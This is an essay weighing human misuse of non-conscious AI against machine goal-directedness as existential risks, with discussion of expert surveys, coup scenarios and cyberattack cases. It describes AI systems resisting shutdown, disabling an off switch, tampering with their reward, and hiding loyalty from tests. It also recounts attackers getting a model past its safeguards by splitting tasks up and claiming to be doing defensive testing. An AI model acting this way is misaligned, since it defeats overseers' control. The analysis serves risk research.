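# Human misuse of unconscious AI and machine goal-directedness: which is the more tractable risk?

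## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence can do grave harm in two ways. People can use it for harmful aims, as when a state uses software to find and arrest dissidents, or a system can work against its operators and do harm that nobody in charge wanted.

Some writers think nearly all the danger from AI comes from the people who give the orders, because machines have no experience or will of their own. Others think it comes mainly from machines that pursue goals nobody intended, whether or not those machines feel anything. The first group will want legal limits on police and armies, and the second will want research on how to keep capable systems under control. Money and political attention are scarce, so it is useful to know which risk is easier to reduce, whether or not it is the larger one.

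### The terms

Misuse is harm that the person or institution directing an AI system intends or knowingly accepts. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. If a secret police force uses a perfectly obedient system to do harm, that is misuse without misalignment. Some harms are neither, such as when police jail the wrong person because of a face-recognition program's error. This becomes misuse only when the police know how often the program fails and keep using it anyway.

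Definitions of misuse vary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an overview of strategies for advanced AI, counts catastrophes that careless users cause by accident as misuse, and puts a stable global dictatorship in a separate category. The narrower definition requires intent, so it includes the dictatorship, which its rulers intend, and excludes pure accidents.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most people's power over the future. Human misuse of AI and machine goal-directedness could each lead to one. A world regime that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow would qualify even if nobody died, so "existential risk" doesn't mean only misalignment, although people often use it that way.

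Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experience, such as the pain of a toothache, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A system without such experience, as a pocket calculator is presumed to be, is called unconscious or non-conscious here. Goal-directedness means choosing actions because they lead to some outcome, and changing them when circumstances change so that the outcome is still reached.

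Goal-directedness and consciousness are separate properties. If you block a chess program's attack on one side of the board, it will find another way to win. Someone dozing in the sun feels the warmth but isn't pursuing a goal. Philosophers dispute whether "real" goals require consciousness, but an opponent can predict the chess program's moves without settling that.

Much academic writing still conflates consciousness with goal-directedness. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share describe an AI out of control in terms of mental states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. They quote Saavedra-Rivano, who draws the line between AI's short-term and long-term effects at the moment when machines acquire self-consciousness. Anyone who took that literally would watch for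 signs of feeling and might miss a system that plans well and feels nothing. Bareis and colleagues are sceptics who want attention moved to the institutions and companies around AI. Their criticism of these descriptions is fair, but it does not apply to accounts that define the danger by planning ability alone.

In the survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 241 AI researchers rated the statement that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. They seem only slightly inclined to agree. The average answer was 0.29 on a scale centred on zero, where positive numbers mean agreement, and the middle half of the answers ran from −1 to 1.

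### Tractability

Tractability is the amount of risk that each added unit of effort removes. If effort rises by ΔE and risk falls by ΔR as a result, tractability is ΔR/ΔE. Some invented numbers show how it can part company with size:

- Risk A: another $1 billion cuts a 20% chance of catastrophe to 19%, or 1 percentage point per billion.
- Risk B: another $1 billion cuts a 5% chance of an equally bad catastrophe to 2%, or 3 percentage points per billion.

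Suppose risk B is a quarter the size of risk A but three times as tractable. Someone with a billion dollars to spend should put it into B, while still agreeing that A is the greater danger.

The word "another" matters in that example because tractability concerns the next unit of effort, and the answer can change as people use up the easy measures. "Equally bad" matters because the catastrophes have to be comparable. The persecution of a minority and the extinction of humanity are not equally bad, so a fair comparison has to weight each probability by the harm. Effort is also not always money. Persuading a government to give up a surveillance system it finds useful takes political effort, which a research budget can't buy directly.

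### From Wiener to the dispute of September 2026

The fear that some people will use thinking machines to rule the rest is about as old as the computer. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and predict what people were likely to do. The state would then be better informed than its citizens in all its dealings with them.

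Wiener took up the idea in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. In the revised edition, he writes that the real danger of Dubarle's machine is that one person or a group could use such machines, "helpless by themselves", to tighten their hold on everyone else. He considers the machine far too crude to win independent control over humanity. He adds that political leaders might get the same result without any machine, through techniques just as indifferent to human possibility.

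This is the classic statement of the misuse view, but its reasoning is narrower than later quotation suggests. Wiener does not say that a machine could never be dangerous by itself, and consciousness plays no part in the argument. The weakness that "saves us so far" is that machines cannot yet cope with the range of chance in human affairs. Wiener can also be fairly quoted in support of the other side. Four pages later, he compares a learning machine to the djinnee in the bottle, which is not obliged to decide as its owner would have. Ten years after the book's first edition, he repeated that worry in the subtitle of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, warning that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies" too fast for their programmers to follow.

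The modern form of the dispute dates from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far better than people at planning could destroy humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. The philosopher John Searle replied in a review that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and so could not set out to destroy anyone. They disagreed partly because they were talking about different things. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for whom the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" on behalf of an objective that may not match what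 people value.

The argument reached a much larger public in September 2026. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for laboratories and countries to cooperate on pacing the development of the most advanced systems. In a poll of about 2,300 people dated 9 September, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the polling firm, Blue Rose Research, of asking leading questions about AI.

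In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) recounts these events but takes the opposite view. He is less afraid of AI than of "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". Searle reached a similar conclusion from almost the reverse premise, that a machine has no motives at all. Franzen expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs on their side if it did not. The claim that misuse is the main danger can therefore rest on premises that contradict each other, and evidence against one may not weaken the other.

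### What kind of disagreement this is

People can disagree about facts, predictions, causes, values or the meanings of words, and evidence helps resolve some of these disagreements much more than others. In *Why They Disagree* (latest version September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out which of these divides people on AI risk. They used episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its guests include many AI researchers and executives.

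Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models, working separately, then extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled every premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative. A third model compared the two versions and settled on a final one. This yielded 1,943 relevant conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral).

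Next, the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For those pairs, the models looked for the premises that conflicted, and marked a conflict as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other. Causal claims made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root disagreements. Claims about current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Value judgements made up 11.1% of the root disagreements.

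For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to three questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones, and whether people can count on inventing countermeasures, as they have in the past, when there is no second chance.

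Eight speakers in the study argued that the risk is human misuse and not autonomous AI, because machines are tools without independent will, so any danger to civilisation begins with people who use them for manipulation, surveillance or weapons. These arguments are on the optimistic side of the existential-risk debate. On the pessimistic side, seven speakers argued that AI concentrated in a few organisations or states, or in a single system, could bring oppressive and possibly permanent control over whole populations. Twelve made the more familiar argument about a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans.

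People on both sides are concerned about human abuse of AI. The eight see it as a reason to stop worrying about machine takeover, while most of the seven see it as a route to existential catastrophe in its own right and can worry about machine takeover as well. Koçak and colleagues describe the difference as whether misuse displaces the risk from autonomous systems or compounds it. This is a causal question, so evidence about how AI systems behave and how states use them should bear on it.

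The tallies depend on the guest list, which one host chose. Speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, so a different list would have given different tallies. The tallies also combine interviews from 2018 with interviews from 2026, when the technology was very different. The models that extracted the arguments added at least one unstated premise in the arguments for 76% of conclusions. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is reassuring, but they checked them against summaries that language models had also written. They did not check the later sorting of disagreements into types.

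The predominance of causes and forecasts is probably the more reliable finding. It held up in a test that accounted for the same conclusions appearing in many pairs, and it agrees with earlier work in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had opposing experts debate the matter over months. The head-counts of eight, seven and twelve are too small to support any conclusion about opinion beyond the podcast.

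### How worried researchers are about each risk

The latest large survey of AI researchers to ask about both authoritarian use and misaligned goals was conducted in October 2023 but did not appear in a journal until October 2025. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern according to 73%, and the same share said so of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set ranked seventh of the eleven by extreme concern.

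The question did not separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so that result is not a clear win for the misuse view. In another part of the survey, 51% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. When asked about Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, 57% of respondents called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. This is one of the few survey answers relevant to tractability, and nobody asked the matching question about misuse. All the answers predate three years of rapid progress.

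More recent studies found some of the same worries in smaller or differently chosen groups. One respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing current risk, rather than evil AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Their most frequent concerns were the concentration of power and AI-driven progress speeding up behind closed doors, though 20 of the 25 also placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 to make forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two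 more of the largest democratic economies would turn authoritarian by 2040, and a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The catastrophe question did not separate misuse from misaligned goals.

The newest comparison of the risks themselves, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a wider panel of 272 experts, including policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. The experts assessed 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce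 the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk is to reduce, and they write that their study leaves the matter "untouched". The drop in each row is about as large for misalignment as for the other risks, but it is an unreliable measure of tractability. The categories do not match the two risks neatly, since centralisation of power includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits as well as political domination. The instructions also set no budget, so one expert may have pictured a few safety tests and another a treaty, and experts may have assumed more effort for some risks than for others.

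## The case that the danger lies with the people who direct the machines

Arguments for worrying more about people than machines often begin with what machines lack. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the citizenship scholar Peter Levine treats Searle's claim that computers want nothing as a reason to attend to the evil that people do. A stronger argument doesn't depend on that claim. If a machine with plans of its own could end human control over the future, the same machine following a person's plans would still pose most of that danger.

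### What the machine has to supply

The argument takes its terms from an account of machine takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power to whoever does them very well. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or political strategy.
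- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out to reach its objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a person could.

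Carlsmith's argument requires a system with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness because it concerns a machine that seeks power for itself. When a person directs the machine, only the advanced capability has to be in the machine. The person can do the planning and judge how to use power, as people have done for as long as they have run governments. Catastrophe then requires a capable machine and a person with harmful goals.

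This doesn't refute Carlsmith, who writes that takeover by power-seeking machines is only one version of the worry about AI. Carlsmith also counts countries and corporations as "human" agents, and adds that the label "need not imply: innocuous".

The three properties are harder to separate than the argument suggests. Strategy is on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, and it is hard to see how a system could beat the best generals without planning. Hacking or weapons design fits the argument better. A system can also plan without having goals of its own. On Carlsmith's definition, a system that only writes a business plan for someone else is not an agentic planner, but one that accepts a task, plans it and carries it out is, even if it has no objectives between tasks.

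Many current AI agents belong in the second group. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes how these agents pursue a goal over many steps without checking back. So in the realistic case, a person chooses the goal and the machine works out how to achieve it. The argument still holds in that case, but some of its practical claims depend on the person doing much more than choosing the goal.

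### The altered paperclip example

The best-known illustration of machine takeover is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Someone builds a very capable system and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system can plan and understands its situation, so it infers that people might interfere and that their bodies contain usable matter. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and humanity dies or permanently loses power.

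In the altered version, the system is just as good at solving production problems but has no robust strategic planning and no grasp of its own situation. A person who wants power makes up for what is missing, and

- writes step-by-step plans that exploit what the system does well;
- makes the decision whenever the work reaches a point that needs strategic judgement;
- hides the operation and keeps others from interfering with it;
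- spreads the system to wherever it adds most to that person's power.

Everyone else ends up dead or permanently powerless, as in the original. One person may survive, perhaps with a few collaborators.

The example shows that it makes no difference to the victims whether a person or a machine did the planning. It is much weaker evidence that the plan would succeed, because being good at making paperclips doesn't give anyone an army. The original story avoids this problem by giving the machine superhuman plans, but in the altered story the plans are only a human's.

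A state intelligence agency is a more believable example. It might have a system that is extraordinarily good at hacking, manipulation and analysis but sets no goals for itself. Officers could use the system to enter foreign governments' networks, distort what people in those countries read and create needs that only the agency can meet. The officers would decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. The agency already has money, staff and legal cover, so it would need less from the system.

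Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It had no aims of its own. People picked the target, collected detailed intelligence and planned for years, and the code did the damage. An AI system could do such damage for people in many fields at once. Stuxnet is good evidence that a tool can be dangerous without agency, but weak evidence that such a tool could cause a catastrophe, because all that work set back only one programme in one country.

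Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a closer match from that year, in which hackers who the company believes were sponsored by the Chinese state chose their targets and then had Claude do most of the work. They broke the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model it was helping with defensive testing. The hackers supplied the strategic awareness and deliberately kept it from the model.

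### Why this danger might come sooner

If catastrophic misuse requires only advanced capability in the machine, and machine takeover requires all three properties, then misuse can't become possible later than takeover. Let C, P and S be the dates at which AI acquires advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Misuse becomes possible at C. Takeover becomes possible at whichever of the three dates is last. The head start of misuse is therefore

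max(C, P, S) − C

which is never less than zero. To take some invented dates, suppose that capability reaches the dangerous level in 2030. If planning and awareness follow in 2036, misuse has a head start of six years. If both are in place by 2028, it has none.

The claim that misuse comes sooner depends on a forecast that machines will become superhuman at powerful tasks well before they can plan strategically. That forecast was easier to believe when language models mostly answered questions than it is now that agents plan and act for their users, although an agent can complete a long task without understanding how to gain and hold power.

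The formula also assumes that misuse and takeover need the same level of capability, which may not be true. A head of state who already commands police and soldiers might need a much less capable machine than one that could take over alone. This seems a better reason to expect misuse first than any guess about the order in which machines will gain their abilities.

However, the most developed scenarios of human-directed catastrophe are not especially near-term. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a very small group could use AI to seize a state. It assumes systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Two of its three main risk factors also require governments or armies to have replaced people with such systems. In April 2025, Forethought described the necessary capabilities as far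 beyond those of systems at the time.

Smaller harms have already occurred. Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded and two hit critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The FBI followed in December with a warning about automated attacks on governments, law enforcement and infrastructure worldwide, as The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports. These attacks show that people misuse AI agents as soon as they can get them. But they are not evidence that misuse became a risk long before machine goal-directedness did, because an agent that can carry out a criminal's plan can also pursue a plan that nobody wanted.

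### Why it might be easier to prevent

One difference that matters for tractability is that states already have tools they can use against human misuse of AI. Courts, police, treaties and controls on who may obtain dangerous things all act on human behaviour. Preventing dangerous machine goals depends on research that may fail, because researchers don't yet know how to specify an objective fully or make sure that a system keeps to it. Forethought believes that countermeasures could cut the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels if work on them starts now.

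That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and there are two reasons to discount it. More policing and more treaties may achieve little where they have already done the easy work. Existing institutions are also much better at restraining criminals than at restraining their own leaders. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it expects that no one person could remove some of them, such as limits built into the AI systems themselves.

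Rulers have always both needed and feared their armies. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians lose control of armed forces, AI gives the state more capacity but leaves the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. This offers some hope, because a provider that can refuse is a check on the ruler, at least while the ruler does not control the provider.

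The second difference is detection. People who work with machines send messages, move money, buy equipment and give orders, while a scheming machine might do all its planning in internal computation that nobody can yet read. Investigators can look for outward signs of a human plot, such as an office acquiring far more hacking capability than its job requires, without understanding how the AI works. Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign through suspicious activity on its own service, then banned the accounts and warned the victims, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

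But many of these traces come from coordination among people, and capable AI reduces the number of people who have to coordinate. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders. This reliance limits what rulers can do, and every extra participant might talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies use internally, points out that a traditional coup takes numerous conspirators but an AI-enabled one might take only a small group. Forethought adds that AI could develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle.

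The plotters could also hide their plan in the machine. In Forethought's example, a chief executive secretly makes the company's AI loyal to one person, and the AI passes its tests and later helps with a coup. This is misuse because a human intends it, but an inspector looking for the hidden loyalty has the same problem as one looking for a hidden goal that nobody intended. Ordinary conspiracies are easier to detect than hidden machine goals, but this advantage shrinks as the conspirators hand more of the work to AI.

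The third difference is scale, which weakens the argument. Limited attention restricts how many systems one person can direct, whereas autonomous systems have no such bottleneck. This should keep human-directed harm smaller and give defenders more time. The human limit began to loosen in 2026. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one set of hacking operations against targets in Japan used 44 AI agents.

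In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system monitored widely used software for security fixes. When a fix appeared, the system compared the old code with the new, inferred what the flaw had been, wrote an attack for it and launched it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. People still built the system and put it to work, but they no longer had to direct each break-in.

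The same case is mixed evidence on detection, because investigators could see the attack far more clearly than the people behind it. The tools were built for speed at the expense of stealth and left plenty of forensic traces. But Google did not name a group or state, and it described the hackers as Russian-speaking based on comments in their code. The system also ran partly on language models that the attackers hosted themselves, which no outside provider can monitor or cut off.

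Carlsmith foresaw this loosening in general terms. If several AI components share a job, people can keep some of the steps, including oversight, for themselves. But as the components get faster and better, the people hold the system back, which creates pressure to automate their steps too. A wrongdoer who gives in to that pressure can do more harm but will know less about what the agents are doing, so the agents may cause some harm that the wrongdoer didn't want.

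### Objections and replies

Someone who accepts everything so far might still think machine agency is the worse danger in the long run, because autonomous systems could operate for decades, adapt without guidance and coordinate in ways that systems under human direction can't. The reply is that nobody knows which danger is greater, but a threat that may be a few years away deserves attention before one that may be decades away. This argument holds only if work on the later threat can wait. If it takes twenty years to learn how to control machine goals, and the dangerous machines are fifteen years off, starting now would already be five years too late.

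Carlsmith's own reasoning offers a better reply. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking machines are especially dangerous because they would resist attempts to stop them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, and Carlsmith thinks harm from AI systems that don't seek power is easier to contain for the same reason. But a hostile person directing such a system can also resist attempts to contain the harm, and may or may not be as formidable an adversary as a superhuman machine.

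Another objection is that the argument only moves agency from the machine to the person and machine together. The pair has advanced capability, planning and awareness, so it meets Carlsmith's conditions. That is correct, and a defender of the argument can accept it. Where the planning happens still matters for policy, because a court can jail a human planner and an investigator can read that person's messages. This answer depends on those practical differences, so it is convincing for Stuxnet, where people planned everything, but much less so for a swarm of agents given one instruction.

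Sceptics also say that misuse is an old problem. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and cyberweapons are all dangerous in the wrong hands, and in the sceptics' view AI stands out because machines might have goals of their own. Defenders reply that advanced AI differs in three ways from earlier dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. One system could serve for research, propaganda, economic disruption and war. Copying it costs almost nothing, whereas each bomb or laboratory is expensive. It can also keep improving, so regulators have to keep adjusting to new capabilities.

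Some evidence supports the point about cheap copies. Google has warned that AI gives attackers with few resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

This reply weakens the case that misuse is tractable, however, because everything that makes AI unlike older weapons also makes it harder for older institutions to control. Defenders of the argument also point out that governments have failed to stop nuclear proliferation completely, that cyberweapons have spread beyond states and that laboratory safety sometimes fails. All of this is reason to fear misuse, but not to think it tractable. The claims that misuse is dangerous and that it is tractable fit together best for the most advanced systems soon after their development, while only a few companies have them and can still control who gets access.

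The hardest objection is that misuse, however terrible, might not be an existential catastrophe, because dictators die and societies have recovered from dreadful wars. The reply is that permanent rule by one person or a small group would be an existential catastrophe, and that a ruler who no longer needed other people might also let them die or kill them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the challenges that very rapid AI progress could bring, also warns that, in the extreme, a single country, company or person could hold almost all global power.

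But the loss of power has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not prove that people will be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts this must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The altered paperclip example includes neither explanation.

In Forethought's explanation, the ruler replaces soldiers, officials and workers with loyal AI after a coup, so strikes and disobedience lose their force. Even the ruler's allies become dispensable. If the coup happens in the country that leads in AI, that country may be able to dominate all the others, and the ruler can use AI systems to preserve and pursue the same goals far into the future.

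This is a coherent route to permanence, but it depends on machines that keep pursuing somebody's goals for decades as circumstances change. Those machines would need the planning and awareness that were removed in the altered example. A tool that needs a human's judgement at every turn can't carry on that person's plans after they die. So misuse might come early with a merely capable machine, but it could plausibly last for ever only with a highly goal-directed one. Nobody has established how much capability, or how weak a defence, would turn a recoverable disaster into an existential one.

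### The danger of obedience

In the Brookings commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025), Eduardo Levy Yeyati makes a similar-sounding but different argument, that people should fear obedient AI more than rebellious AI. He thinks HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills the crew because it follows the logic of its mission, is a better guide to the real danger than Skynet, which turns on humans to preserve itself in the *Terminator* films. He also thinks the debate over whether machines are conscious distracts from that danger.

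The worry is that people will specify goals badly. An AI told to maximise profit might treat regulators as an obstacle to remove, and one told to end poverty might redefine the word. Levy Yeyati already sees this pattern in trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash and in YouTube's recommendations, which promoted controversy and misinformation because such content kept people watching.

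None of this requires a malicious user. A tyrant who orders a massacre and gets one is misusing the machine, because it did what he meant. HAL is a case of misalignment, because its masters got what they asked for but not what they meant. Both cases can be called "obedience", so it is easy to cite the Brookings argument in support of the wrong side.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which came to light in 2015, helps to distinguish human misuse from machine goal-directedness. Engineers there deliberately programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, imagines asking an AI for engine software that gives the best performance and still passes the test. Unless someone ruled it out, the AI might come up with the same cheat, and the company would be pleased with the result without knowing how it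 was achieved. The cars would pollute just as much, even though nobody had intended the fraud.

Schneier considers accidental harm worse than deliberate hacking with AI, because people might never find out about it. This gives only limited support to the claim that misuse is easier to detect, because Volkswagen's cheat went undetected for years even though some people knew about it.

The two cases can also overlap, since misalignment becomes misuse once a company knows about the harm and keeps the system running for profit. Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, dislikes headlines about AI "going rogue" because they deflect responsibility from whoever gave the instructions, often the AI company itself.

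Levy Yeyati's analysis for Brookings gives little support to the hope that existing institutions can make the risk tractable. In Levy Yeyati's view, drug-style approval assumes a product that stays the same, while agents adapt after release. Financial circuit breakers respond to abnormal patterns, which an agent could learn to avoid. Nuclear safety rules assume that the dangerous material stays in one place, but software doesn't. All existing rules, on this account, assume that a human makes the decisions at critical points.

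The commentary then recommends stress tests, incident reports, liability rules and licences for high-risk models, and cites aviation and nuclear safety as examples. Its pessimism is therefore better read as a claim about existing rules than about regulation in general. That pessimism also applies less to deliberate misuse, because a human still decides what the system is for and the law can hold that person responsible.

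The arguments about tyrants and genies do overlap on the loss of other people's involvement. Rulers and executives have always given orders that went wrong. In Schneier and Raghavan's view, the main change with AI is how quickly a wish is carried out and how few people have to agree to it first. An official can refuse an order because it is cruel, or query it because it is badly worded. If an AI agent carries out the order instead, there may be nobody to do either.

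## The case that the danger lies in machine goals

People who fear machine goals start from the observation that money, time and freedom from interference help with most plans, whatever their purpose. If a system's goal conflicts with what people want, and the system plans well enough to see that power would help, it has a reason to take power away from people, even if nobody orders it to and it feels nothing.

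### Different goals, similar means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it, most fully in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom first claims that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it, so a system could be as intelligent as you like and pursue only the digits of pi. This is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's second claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means. The main ones are:

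- staying in operation, since a system can't pursue its goal once it is off;
- keeping its present goal, since a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one;
- reasoning better;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

A system with the goal of calculating pi would always benefit from more computers. People might switch it off, and they use land and electricity that could serve the computers. So it has a reason to get people out of the way, even though its goal has nothing to do with them.

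Carlsmith defends a narrower claim, which covers only systems that have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness and already pursue a goal their designers didn't intend. He expects such systems to seek power by default, but treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might have a faulty goal that makes it supply only one of two towns during certain storms. This misalignment could be very harmful, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future unless the system also did something like hack into other computers to plan the supply better, or resist engineers who tried to take control.

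### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

In a reply that MIRI quotes, Russell argues that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

A hypothetical farm sits beside a river that holds 100 units of water. A system controls the pumps, and its only objective is to maximize the harvest. If it draws w units, the harvest is 20√w tonnes, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

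| Water drawn | Harvest (tonnes) | Water left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 50 |
| 81 | 180 | 19 |
| 99 | 199 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 |

The hundredth unit adds one tonne and dries up the river. A farmer would stop long before that, but the system continues because its objective counts any extra tonne as a gain and gives the river no weight.

Suppose the farmers try to fix this by requiring the system to leave 30 units in the river. It then draws exactly 70, and the harvest falls to 167 tonnes. But if there is also a well holding 30 units, which the rule doesn't mention, the system empties the well and the harvest returns to 200 tonnes.

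Similar arithmetic applies to the off switch. If there is a 10% chance that the farmers will turn off the pumps before the season starts, which would mean no harvest, the expected harvest is 0.9 × 200 = 180 tonnes. A plan that begins by disabling the switch raises it to 200 tonnes. A system with strategic awareness could find that plan, but an ordinary pump controller could not, because it has no model of farmers or switches.

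Russell's word "often" matters because the trouble comes when the goal competes with the thing it neglects. If the crops rotted with more than 60 units of water, the system would stop at 60 and the river would survive by luck. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect such competition to be common, because energy, money and computing power are useful for nearly any goal.

### How ordinary instructions could lead there

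In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes several routes to a "rogue AI", an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. In the simplest, a case of misuse, someone deliberately builds the system and tells it to kill people.

The other routes need no malice. To achieve a person's goal, a system must work out its own steps, and each step is a smaller goal that nobody chose. Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI identifies humans as the main obstacle and designs a virus that kills much of the population, because nobody had told it clearly enough what counted as harm. In another example, a military AI is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. It concludes that it needs more experience and data, classes the enemy's people as obstacles, and acts in ways its commanders never intended.

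A system might also take control of its own reward. Developers train many systems with a numerical reward for good results, and a system that can tamper with the number can get a high reward without producing those results. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to receive pleasurable brain stimulation and kept pressing it when they should have been eating. Bengio worries that maintaining the reward would outweigh everything else for such a system, including any rules against harming people.

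Bengio compares such systems with companies. Society wants useful goods and services from companies but gives them a measurable substitute goal, profit within the law. Some companies lobby to change the law, or pollute and pay the fine because it is smaller than the profit. This is fair evidence that a powerful organisation can achieve its stated goal while defeating the purpose of that goal. It is also evidence for the other side, because governments did eventually pass antitrust and environmental laws. Bengio fears a system that is cleverer than the largest company and can act without employees.

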